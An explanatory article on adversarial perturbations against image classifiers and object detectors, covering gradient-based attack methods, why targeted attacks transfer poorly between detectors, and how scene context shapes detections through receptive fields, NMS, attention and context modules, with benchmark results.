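# Why adversarial attacks transfer poorly to object detectors, and the role of scene context

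## Object detectors, adversarial perturbations and transfer

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label, such as "dog" or "bicycle", and a confidence score. Autonomous driving, video surveillance and medical imaging all use object detectors. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels that an attacker computes to make a model's output wrong. A person viewing the altered image usually notices nothing, or at most faint noise.

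Perturbations computed on one model often fool other models too. Researchers call this transfer, and it means that keeping a model's weights secret does not fully protect the model. Most research on transfer concerns image classifiers, which give a single label to a whole image. Transfer is weaker on object detectors, especially when the attacker wants a particular object to receive a particular wrong label. One explanation is that a detector's prediction for each object depends partly on its context, meaning the background and the other objects in the picture, so a single changed label conflicts with that context. Competing explanations involve the form of a detector's output, the features it has learned and the network that extracts them.

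### From an image to a list of boxes

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) introduced a detector that attack papers still use heavily as a test model. When the detector processes a photograph of a dog next to a bicycle, 1000 pixels wide and 600 high, the image first passes through the backbone, a stack of convolutional layers pretrained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The backbone outputs a feature map, a coarse grid with one cell for every 16 pixels in each direction, so about 60 by 40 cells for this photograph. Each cell holds a few hundred numbers describing the image around that point. Many later detectors add a neck, a set of layers that merges feature maps of several resolutions to help detect objects of different sizes. The original Faster R-CNN has no neck and works at a single resolution.

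The head turns features into boxes. Faster R-CNN does this in two stages. In the first, a small network slides over the feature map and evaluates nine reference boxes, called anchors, at every position, covering three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor, the network outputs an objectness score, which estimates whether the box holds any object, and four numbers that shift and stretch the box to fit. The sliding window is three cells wide, but with the VGG-16 backbone it responds to a patch of the image 228 pixels across, so the score of a small object already depends on pixels outside its box.

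This produces roughly 20,000 candidate boxes for one photograph. Most cover background, and many of the others overlap on the same two objects. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates by keeping the highest-scoring box, discarding every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeating this with the remaining boxes. This leaves about 2,000 proposals, and at test time Ren and colleagues passed at most the best 300 to the second stage. That stage gathers the features inside each proposal, scores the proposal against every class and adjusts the box again. A last round of NMS within each class leaves the final list of detections, such as a dog with confidence 0.9 and a bicycle with confidence 0.7.

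One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes across the whole grid in a single pass, which is usually faster. YOLO and RetinaNet are the common examples. FCOS is also one-stage but doesn't use anchors. At each location of the feature map, it directly predicts the distances to the four sides of the box. Recent YOLO versions such as YOLOX are also anchor-free.

DETR replaces much of this machinery with a transformer, an architecture in which each element can draw on information from all the others. It outputs a fixed number of predictions, and training matches each true object to exactly one of them, so DETR does not rely on NMS, as Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues note in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (2024). DINO is a later and more accurate detector of the DETR type, unrelated to the method of the same name for training backbones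 without labels. The choice of backbone is separate from the choice of detector family. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) tests Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DETR with the same convolutional backbone, ResNet-50, and DINO with a transformer backbone, Swin.

### Scoring a detector and scoring an attack

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well two boxes overlap by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around the dog is 100 pixels square and the detector's box is the same size but sits 20 pixels to the right. The two share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The detection counts as correct under the common threshold of 0.5 but not under a threshold of 0.7.

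The standard accuracy score, mean average precision (mAP), uses such a threshold. For each class, the average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision (the share of detections so far that are right) against recall (the share of true objects found so far), taking detections in order of confidence. For example, a test set might contain two dogs and two bicycles. The detector reports dogs at confidence 0.9 (right), 0.8 (wrong) and 0.6 (right). Precision is 1 at the first dog found and 2/3 at the second, so the AP is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ = 0.83. For bicycles, it makes one correct report at 0.7 and misses the other, so the AP is 0.5. The mAP is the mean over the two classes, 0.67.

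Suppose an attacker changes the label of the first dog detection to "bicycle" without changing its box or confidence. The dog list now starts with an error and recovers only one dog, so its AP is 0.25. The bicycle list now starts with a false bicycle, and its AP also falls to 0.25. This one label change lowers the mAP from 0.67 to 0.25. If the detection had disappeared instead, the mAP would have dropped to 0.38, but nobody could tell from the score alone which kind of error had occurred.

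Papers also define mAP differently. Winter and colleagues average over classes at a single IoU threshold of 0.5. On that measure, their unattacked detectors score between 75.8% (YOLOv3) and 89.6% (DINO) on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of test photographs. Nguyen and colleagues use "mAP" only for an average over several IoU thresholds, which generally gives lower figures for the same detector.

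Papers on changing labels tend to report a fooling rate instead, the share of attacked images that meet the attacker's success criterion. Each paper sets its own criterion, so fooling rates from different papers are seldom comparable. EBAD, an attack computed on several detectors together, succeeds on an image when the object whose label the attacker wants to change has the target label in a box with an IoU above 0.3. Winter and colleagues contrast this with an attack that makes objects disappear, which is evaluated with an IoU of 0.5 and a confidence threshold that varies by detector. Another vanishing attack, in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, counts as successful only if every box in the image is gone.

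### Computing a perturbation

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255. In mathematical terms it is a bound on the L-infinity norm of the perturbation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to ε of 16 or less, because people see changes of that size as slight noise if they see them at all. Their iterative method, which later papers call I-FGSM (iterative fast gradient sign method), repeats one simple update:

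$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x$$

Here x is the original image, y its true label and α the step size. The model's loss J is high when the model gives the true label a low probability. The sign of the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. Because the method ignores the gradient's size, every value with a nonzero gradient moves by α. Clip then keeps each value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255.

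Suppose ε is 8, α is 1 and a pixel's red value is 120. If the gradient with respect to that value is −0.0003, its sign is −1 and the value drops to 119. If the gradient stays negative, the value reaches 112 after eight steps. A ninth step would lower it to 111, but clipping returns it to 112. Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is ten when ε is 8.

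To target a chosen wrong label, the attacker replaces y with that label and changes the plus sign to a minus, so that each step makes the target label more probable. Kurakin and colleagues chose the label the classifier rated least likely, because otherwise many of the errors would be minor, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues' version of projected gradient descent (PGD), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes the same signed step as I-FGSM and then projects the result back into the set of allowed images. In practice, the two methods differ mostly in their settings. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that the usual I-FGSM divides the budget evenly over the steps and so cannot leave the allowed range, whereas PGD starts from a random point within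 the budget and can take steps of any size, so it needs the projection. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered closely. They took this as evidence that other attacks relying on gradients alone would not do much better. These experiments attacked the same model that supplied the gradients, and a high loss on that model does not guarantee a high loss on a different one.

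On a detector the update stays the same, but the loss has more parts. It typically sums terms for the class, position and objectness of many candidate boxes, and the attacker chooses which terms to target. Detector papers also use ε inconsistently, which matters when comparing results. Winter and colleagues found that ε bounds the final perturbation in EBAD but only each step in CAA, an attack that uses context.

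### What the attacker can see, and why perturbations transfer

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a query-based attack, the attacker lacks the weights but can submit images and use the model's outputs, which may include scores or only final labels, to adjust the perturbation. A long series of queries may expose the attacker. In a transfer attack, the attacker needs neither weights nor queries, and instead computes the perturbation on surrogate models and applies it to the target model, here a black-box detector. Many papers also call query-based attacks "black-box", so the term alone does not specify how much access the attacker had.

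*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) traces the discovery of transfer to Szegedy and colleagues in 2014. Transfer is surprising because the attacker fits the perturbation to one model's weights, and the other model has different weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give a well-known explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a function f of the image a useful feature if it correlates with the label y. With two classes, where y is +1 or −1, this means that the average of y·f(x) is positive. The feature is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. Features that are useful but not robust are real patterns in the data, too faint or too strange for people to use. Training still rewards a classifier for using them. Two classifiers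 trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses these shared features in one model will then reverse them in the other.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, perturbed each training image until a classifier assigned it to a different class, and relabelled it with that class. Every new label looks wrong to a person. Yet a new classifier trained on this set, with each original class mapped to one fixed wrong class, reached 43.7% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with about 10% for guessing. They also trained five architectures on a set made this way with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from that set were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the ResNet-50.

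Five architectures are a small sample, and the result is a correlation. The theory also leaves room for other kinds of adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer, and a classifier cannot learn much from them. This fits the theory's account of transfer, but it shows that not every perturbation works through shared features. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists several competing explanations, including the shape of the loss surface around the adversarial image, but results on the role of that shape conflict. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) says the field still lacks a general theory.

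There is better evidence that transfer depends on the pair of models. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the share of adversarial examples that transfer can range from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors. Closely related models, such as a smaller and a larger DenseNet, tend to learn similar feature extractors, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between them. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found the same dependence among models that separate real images from generated ones. A shared backbone mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. A low transfer rate can therefore mean that the surrogate was a poor match, so by itself it is weak evidence that the attacked model is robust.

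### Making perturbations transfer between classifiers

The plain iterated attack transfers badly, for a reason that *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes as a trade-off. A single large step underfits the surrogate and often fails even there. Many small greedy steps fool the surrogate almost every time, but they settle into weak points peculiar to that model. Four families of methods try to avoid this:

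- Momentum methods such as MI-FGSM add up gradients over the steps, which steadies the direction of the update.
- Input-transformation methods compute the gradient on resized, shifted or mixed copies of the image, so that the perturbation does not depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.
- Feature methods disturb the intermediate layers of the surrogate, where different models have more in common than in their final outputs.
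- Ensemble methods attack several surrogates together, on the reasoning that a perturbation which fools all of them is more likely to fool one more.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions, using 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16. The table shows the share of images that each model misclassified under one or two representative attacks from each approach. The surrogate was a ResNet-50. VGG-16 is another convolutional network, and ViT is a transformer.

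| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Iterated (I-FGSM) | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Momentum (MI-FGSM) | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| Resizing and padding (DIM) | 98.7% | 71.0% | 27.5% |
| Intermediate features (FIA) | 98.0% | 71.2% | 12.6% |
| Ensemble of four convolutional networks | 99.4% | 100.0% (also a surrogate) | 32.2% |

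In the first two rows, iterating doubles success on the surrogate but lowers it on both other models. Newer methods transfer much better. OPS, which applies random transformations and random disturbances during the gradient computation, fooled VGG-16 on 98.8% of images and ViT on 90.6%. These rates are averages over many images, but *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites earlier work by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given example will transfer to an unseen model.

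### What the attacker wants

All the figures in the table are for untargeted attacks, in which any wrong label counts as success. Targeted attacks, in which only the target label counts, are much harder to transfer. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues reported that untargeted examples transferred easily between large classifiers, while targeted examples made with the methods of the time almost never kept their target label. They introduced the first ensemble attack, which produced targeted examples that kept their label in a large proportion of cases. The gap has since narrowed but not closed. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the success rate of OPS fell from 98.8% to 19.7% on VGG-16 when the attack was targeted, and from 90.6% to 13.0% on ViT, even though the targeted attacks ran for 300 steps and the untargeted ones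 for ten. The best targeted result on ViT from a single ResNet-50 surrogate was 41.5%, by L2T, a method that learns which image transformations to combine.

A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier, which can only give the wrong label, and most published attacks aim for one of four outcomes. To change the label of an object that the detector still finds, the attacker raises another class's score for the boxes on that object. To make an object vanish, the attacker lowers its objectness or class scores until no box remains. To invent an object, the attacker raises those scores where there is nothing. To disrupt detection more generally, the attacker increases the detector's whole loss and accepts any mixture of errors. A few attacks have other aims, such as shifting boxes or slowing the detector by flooding NMS with candidates.

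The wrong-label attack with a chosen target is the detector attack most similar to a targeted attack on a classifier, but it must meet more conditions. The box must stay on the victim object, and the target label must win there while the rest of the scene remains in view. Attacks of this type have adopted the ensemble method from attacks on classifiers, but it transfers less well between detectors than between classifiers. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, the two attacks of this type that they tested, with YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, cut DINO's mAP by less than 5% of its original value.

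## How the detection of one object comes to depend on the rest of the image

Cai, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* that detectors are hard to attack because they take "a holistic view of the image", so detecting one object often depends on the others. Papers on improving detectors describe the same models in nearly opposite terms. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Relation Networks for Object Detection* that every leading detector of the time still recognised objects individually. Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo (2026) say in *Context-Aware Feature-Fusion for Co-occurring Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that conventional detector heads process each region largely independently.

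The two descriptions fit different parts of a detector. The head classifies each box separately, but the features it receives already carry information from elsewhere in the image. This implicit coupling is not designed but develops in training, because objects tend to appear in regular settings. Boats are usually on water, and a computer mouse is usually near a laptop. If surrounding pixels help predict a label, training tends to make the network use them. Explicit coupling comes from a component that designers add so that regions or candidate objects can exchange information. Either kind can carry influence from the background, from other objects or from both. The source of the influence matters to an attacker, because relabelling a second object can help only if objects influence one another.

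### Receptive fields

A feature in a convolutional network depends only on a limited region of the image, called its receptive field. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the theoretical receptive field, which contains every pixel that can affect the feature, from the effective receptive field, which contains only the pixels with a non-negligible effect. The paper measures a pixel's effect by the partial derivative of the feature with respect to that pixel.

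Central pixels have more effect because more paths through the network connect them to the feature. Take a one-dimensional network of ten layers in which each unit adds up two neighbouring units of the layer below. A unit at the top depends on 11 pixels. The middle pixel reaches it by 252 different paths, and the pixel at either end by only one. As layers accumulate, these counts approach a Gaussian curve. For n layers with equal weights and kernels k pixels wide, its standard deviation is

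$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

while the theoretical field is n(k − 1) + 1 pixels wide. With 24 layers of three-pixel kernels, σ is 4 pixels and the theoretical width is 49. With 96 layers, the theoretical width grows to 193 but σ only doubles, to 8. Depth therefore extends the reach of a feature much faster than it spreads the influence.

The formula leaves out nonlinearities and training, so Luo and colleagues also measured trained networks. One network, which labels every pixel of a street scene, had a theoretical field of 505 by 505 pixels. Its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after, still under a tenth of the theoretical area. The growth suggests that the network learned to use more distant pixels. Downsampling also widens the effective field, while skip connections, which let a signal bypass layers, narrow it. None of these networks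 was an object detector, so the figures are only a rough guide to how far context reaches in a detector.

Ren and colleagues call the 228-pixel patch behind each Faster R-CNN proposal score an "effective" receptive field, but they mean the theoretical one. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses "effective" the same way. If an object 40 pixels square is at the centre of this patch, 97% of the patch lies outside the object's box, but most of those pixels will have little effect on the score.

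A second object can change any feature whose receptive field it enters, though one touching the first object's box usually matters far more than one across the room. Convolutions treat background and objects alike, so a boat's features can pick up the water around it or the boat moored next to it. An attacker's gradient consists of the derivatives of the victim object's score with respect to the image's pixels. These can be nonzero outside the object's box, so changing pixels there can still change its score.

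### Feature pyramids and region pooling

R-CNN, an ancestor of Faster R-CNN, cropped each proposal from the image and classified the crop, so the classifier had little access to the rest of the image. Faster R-CNN first runs its convolutions over the whole image. Its region pooling step then takes the part of the feature map under each proposal and summarises it in a small grid of fixed size. The features in that grid therefore contain some information from outside the proposal.

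A feature pyramid brings in more. Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*, start from four maps of a ResNet backbone, with one cell for every 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. The network doubles the resolution of the coarsest map, adds it to the next finer one, and repeats this down to the finest. A proposal of width w and height h then takes its features from level

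$$k = \lfloor 4 + \log_2(\sqrt{wh}/224) \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. A box 56 pixels square goes to level 2, the finest map, where it covers 14 by 14 cells, and region pooling reduces these to 7 by 7. Each of those cells includes values passed down from the coarsest map, where a single cell is 32 pixels wide and depends on a much larger part of the image. So the pyramid adds the widest surroundings to the features of small objects, whose own pixels offer the least information. Lin and colleagues wanted richer features at fine resolution, and the extra context is a by-product.

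Hu and colleagues tested whether a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, but no pyramid, would gain from more context. When they also gave the head the features of a region twice as large as each box, mAP on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, rose from 29.6 to 30.4. Adding an average of features over the whole image brought no improvement. They suggest, but did not test, that large receptive fields may already supply much of the context. This would also explain why an older technique, rescoring detections by how often their classes appear together, stopped helping once detectors became deep networks.

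### Competition between candidates

Boxes also affect one another without exchanging any features. Faster R-CNN, for example, passes only the 300 highest-ranked proposals to its second stage. If the only good proposal for a faint, distant bicycle ranks 290th, a perturbation elsewhere that lifts 20 background boxes above it pushes it down to 310th. The second stage then never processes it, even though its own score is unchanged. A large, clear object is less likely to be lost this way because it usually has several proposals near the top.

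The final round of NMS, which runs within each class, can delete a real object's box. *Soft-NMS* (Bodla, Singh and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two overlapping horses, detected with confidences of 0.95 and 0.8. If each horse's box is 200 pixels wide and 150 high, and the second is 80 pixels to the right of the first, the boxes share 120 × 150 = 18,000 pixels and together cover 42,000, so their IoU is 0.43. This is above 0.3, the default threshold in the detectors that Bodla and colleagues tested, so NMS keeps the higher-scoring box and deletes the other.

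An attacker can change this outcome for the second horse without altering its score. If the attacker lowers the first horse's confidence to 0.75, it falls below the second's, so the detector keeps the second box and deletes the first. If the attacker relabels the first horse as a cow, the detector keeps both boxes, because boxes with different labels do not suppress each other. The same rule can make a wrong-label attack fail. If the attacker relabels a horse as a person, the detector may delete its box, because the rider's box overlaps it and has a higher confidence.

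Soft-NMS keeps the second horse's box on the list of detections but multiplies its score by 1 − IoU, which lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.46.

Other designs learn from data how candidate detections compete. Hu and colleagues replaced NMS with a small network that compares the candidates of a class and estimates which are duplicates, which raised mAP from 29.6 to 30.3. Removing the candidates' confidence ranks lowered it to 26.6, while removing their appearance features lowered it only to 29.9. Comparing scores and positions evidently mattered much more than comparing appearance. *Learned Non-Maximum Suppression for 3D Object Detection* (2026) goes further and lets each detection draw on all the others in the frame.

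Ranking and NMS make detections depend on one another, but they do not test whether the labels are plausible together. For example, NMS does not raise a chair's score because a table was also detected. The background affects ranking and NMS only where it produces a false box.

### Attention in DETR

DETR replaces competition by fixed rules with attention, an operation in which each element takes a weighted average over all the elements. For element i, the network multiplies its features by learned matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, give the weight of element j in the output z for element i as

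$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights for each element add up to one. If there are three elements and the exponents for the first are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. When a change to the third element raises its exponent from 0 to 3, the weights become 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The first element's output now consists mostly of information from the third, although nothing about the first element has changed.

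DETR's encoder applies self-attention to the cells of the backbone's feature map. A photograph of 1000 by 600 pixels gives roughly 600 cells, and each cell can draw on every other in a single step, however far apart they are and whether they show background or objects. Removing the encoder lowered accuracy on COCO by 3.9 points overall and by 6.0 points on large objects. Carion and colleagues think the encoder mainly helps to separate objects from one another, since its attention maps already pick out individual objects. The drop is therefore not evidence that DETR uses the rest of the scene to choose labels.

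The decoder takes 100 object queries, learned vectors that each become one prediction. In every decoder layer, the queries attend to one another and to the encoder's output. A small network then turns each query into a box and a class, or into "no object", independently of the others.

The training loss encourages these queries to exchange information. For each training image, the Hungarian algorithm pairs every true object with a different prediction to minimize the total matching cost. A pair's cost falls as the predicted probability of the right class rises, and grows with the error in the box. If two predictions place equally good boxes on the same dog, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the algorithm matches the dog to the first. The loss then pushes the second towards "no object", even though it also detected the dog. Both predictions draw on the same image features, so the second query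 needs some information about the first to predict "no object" reliably.

Carion and colleagues checked this by running NMS after each decoder layer. It improved accuracy by removing duplicates after the first layer, where the queries have not yet exchanged information. The benefit shrank with each layer, and after the last one NMS slightly reduced accuracy by deleting correct detections. *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) also attributes the lack of duplicates to self-attention trained with this loss. One-to-one matching remains common in DETR-type detectors, though *Beyond Hungarian* (Qiu, Li and Long, 2026) proposes a way to train without it.

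The matching loss trains the queries to avoid duplicate detections, but it has no term that rewards plausible combinations of classes, such as a chair beside a table. The same attention can still carry information about which classes appear together if that improves predictions.

A test by Carion and colleagues shows how strongly objects can affect one another in DETR. They filled a ten-by-ten grid with copies of one object and hid some of the cells, so the copies stayed the same size however many were visible. DETR found all the copies when up to 50 were visible, but only 30 on average when all 100 were. The images were very unlike its training data, so the result is weak evidence about normal scenes.

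### Modules built to use context

Some designers add context to a detector on purpose. Hu and colleagues insert relation modules into the head of Faster R-CNN, where each module adds to the features of proposal n a weighted sum of the features of all proposals m. The weight is

$$\omega^{mn} = \frac{\omega_G^{mn}\exp(\omega_A^{mn})}{\sum_k \omega_G^{kn}\exp(\omega_A^{kn})}$$

ω_A measures how well the appearance features of the two proposals match, as in ordinary attention. The geometric factor ω_G depends on their relative position and size, and is zero for arrangements the network has learned to ignore. Adding two such modules raised mAP on COCO from 29.6 to 31.9. Adding layers of similar size without relations raised it only to 29.9, so network size alone does not explain the gain.

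It is less clear what information passes between the proposals. In one example, a person contributed strongly to the detection of a glove, which is context from another object. In another, the strongest contributions to the detection of a bicycle came from other boxes on the same bicycle. Part of the gain may therefore come from combining several boxes on one object. Hu and colleagues say that they do not yet understand what the modules learn.

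Liu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Structure Inference Net*, try to separate the scene from the other objects. Their detector, also based on Faster R-CNN, sends two messages to each proposal. The scene message is a summary of the whole image. The object message combines the features of the other proposals, weighted by appearance and relative position. Learned gates decide how much of each message to mix into the proposal's own features. On PASCAL VOC 2007, the detector's results with each message were:

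| Version | mAP | AP for boats | AP for cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN baseline | 68.8 | 54.0 | 79.9 |
| Scene message only | 70.2 | 60.9 | 86.0 |
| Object message only | 70.3 | 57.6 | 79.9 |

With both messages, mAP reached 70.5, barely more than with either alone, so the two probably carry much of the same information. They are also not fully separate, because a summary of the whole image includes the other objects in it. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain for boats to the surrounding water, but cats, which have no such typical background, gained almost as much. The object message mainly improved the position of boxes and removed duplicates, which is not quite the same as using one object's label to support another's.

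The scene message also caused an error in an image of an aeroplane on a river. The baseline detected the aeroplane correctly, but the version with the scene message labelled it a boat because context overrode the object's appearance. Context works against a wrong-label attack in the same way whenever the target label is unusual for the scene.

These gains conflict with the finding by Hu and colleagues that adding a whole-image average does not improve detection. Either of two differences between the detectors could explain the disagreement. Structure Inference Net uses a shallower backbone, VGG-16, and its gates can admit scene information selectively, whereas Hu and colleagues appended the average to each proposal's features.

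Newer results are also mixed. Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo combined attention between region features with a single summary of the 32 or 64 most confident proposals, which mainly describes candidate objects, unlike an average over the whole image. On two driving-scene datasets, average precision rose from 31.0 to 33.0 on BDD100K but fell from 36.4 to 35.5 on Cityscapes. They also scored how closely the combinations of predicted classes matched the true ones. On Cityscapes, the baseline scored 0.972 out of 1 and the new module 0.973. A detector can score well on this measure just by recognising each object correctly, so the baseline's high score is not evidence that it uses context.

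### What image classifiers share

An image classifier has some of these routes but not others:

| Route | Source of influence | Present in an image classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive fields | Background and objects, mostly nearby | Yes |
| Feature pyramid and region pooling | Background and objects around each box | Not normally |
| Proposal ranking and NMS | Other candidate boxes | No |
| Attention between image locations | Background and objects at any distance | In transformers such as ViT |
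| Attention between object queries | Other candidate objects | No |
| Scene modules | The whole image | No separate module, as one label already covers the whole image |
| Relation modules | Other candidate objects | No |

Classifiers can rely heavily on the background, and detectors inherit some of this reliance from backbones pretrained on classification. Since both use context implicitly through their receptive fields, that use alone cannot explain why attacks transfer worse between detectors than between classifiers. Unlike a classifier, a detector can make several predictions about the same image, and these can conflict.

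Most detectors in attack experiments do not explicitly compare their predictions for different objects. Of the eight that Cai and colleagues list, only DETR and Deformable DETR let candidate objects exchange information through attention. In the others, which include Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and RetinaNet, one object can affect another's label only through shared image features or competition between boxes. Even the relation modules exchange features and do not feed finished labels back into the classification of other objects. Relabelling a chair as a bird can therefore make the detector more likely to predict a second bird only if the perturbation also changes features that the second prediction depends on.

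## Experiments on how much detectors rely on context

A detector's architecture determines which parts of an image can affect a prediction, but experiments are needed to measure how much they do. Most of these experiments keep an object's own pixels fixed, change something around it and run the detector again. For attacks that relabel several objects together, it matters whether the experiment changed the background or the other objects, and whether the detector then missed the object or gave it a different label.

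### Swapping the background

The most detailed experiment of this kind is *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026), a benchmark that starts from photographs in the COCO validation set. It tests five detectors: Faster R-CNN, three DETR-type transformer detectors (Deformable DETR, D-FINE and RF-DETR) and YOLO26M, a recent one-stage model. For the main test, Zlotnikov and colleagues took 1,079 photographs, each with a single labelled object from one of 30 classes, such as a bus, a horse or a couch. They cut out each object along its outline and pasted it onto 30 photographs from Places365, a large collection with scene labels. They softened the edges and adjusted the object's brightness by up to 15% to suit its new surroundings. The new backgrounds contained no detectable objects, so any detection should come from the pasted one.

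The backgrounds ranged from scenes where the object's class is common to scenes where it is rare. To order them, the benchmark uses a compatibility score called normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(o,p) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{P(o,p)}{P(o)\,P(p)}}{-\log_2 P(o,p)}$$

P(o) is the share of images that contain object o, P(p) is the share that show scene p, and P(o,p) is the share that do both. The numerator compares how often the object and scene occur together to how often they would by chance. The denominator keeps the score between −1 (never together) and 1 (always together), where 0 means the two are independent.

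As an invented example, suppose that out of a million images, 10,000 contain a pizza and 3,000 show a pizzeria. By chance, 30 images would have both. If 2,000 images have both, the numerator is log₂(0.002/0.00003) = 6.06, the denominator is 8.97 and the score is 0.68. If only 3 have both, a tenth of what chance predicts, the score is −3.32/18.35 = −0.18, which is only slightly below zero.

To get real counts, Zlotnikov and colleagues ran YOLO-World, a detector that takes class names as text input, on about 1.8 million Places365 images. Pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with zen gardens. When they recomputed the scores from each tested detector's outputs, the new scores correlated with the original ones at 0.68 to 0.78.

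All five detectors missed far more objects on the new backgrounds. The table gives changes relative to the original photographs, averaged over the compatibility range, and the share of the original average precision (AP) that each detector kept.

| Detector | Missed objects | False detections | All detections | AP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% | 81% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% | 87% |
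| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% | 89% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% | 78% |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | −36% | 93% |

The percentage rise in missed objects depends on how many a detector missed to begin with. For a detector that originally missed 10 objects in 100, a rise of 227% would mean missing about 33. Faster R-CNN has the largest rise and Deformable DETR the smallest, yet Faster R-CNN keeps more of its AP, so the first column does not rank the detectors by their reliance on context. The experiment's design probably explains part of the fall in false detections. Ordinary photographs contain clutter that a detector can mistake for an object, whereas the replacement backgrounds had already been screened to exclude detectable objects.

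The size of the effect also depends on how the experimenters choose and weight the backgrounds. When Zlotnikov and colleagues ranked backgrounds by raw co-occurrence, without correcting for how common each object is, the change in missed objects ranged from −15% for YOLO26M to +23% for RF-DETR. When they used a text-similarity score with no visual information, missed objects rose by 40% to 126%. The drop in total detections was more consistent, at 32% to 43% in both versions, so it is a firmer result than the figure of 90% to 227%.

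Pasting leaves traces that could confuse a detector, so Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the test with five levels of blending, from raw copy-and-paste to heavy smoothing. The size of the losses varied, but their relation to compatibility kept the same shape. In another test, they moved objects within their original photographs and filled the holes left behind with generated background. Missed objects rose by only 16% on average, with almost no change for YOLO26M and a rise of 41% for Faster R-CNN.

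### Lost boxes and lost confidence

A detector can miss an object because the right box scores below the confidence threshold, which was 0.25 here, or because the detector outputs no suitable box. To separate these cases, Zlotnikov and colleagues counted an object as having a candidate if any box overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5 and had a score of at least 0.01. For this analysis, they evaluated one randomly chosen object in each of 4,952 photographs, most of which contained several objects, and divided the results into fifths by compatibility.

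| Compatibility (NPMI) | Change in share of objects with a candidate | Change in candidates' mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

If 900 of 1,000 objects had a candidate in their original photographs, about 700 would still have one in the least compatible scenes. The confidence scores of those remaining candidates would be almost as high as before. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered only some of the missed objects. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that an unfamiliar context mainly prevents candidates from forming and, to a lesser extent, lowers the confidence of those that do form.

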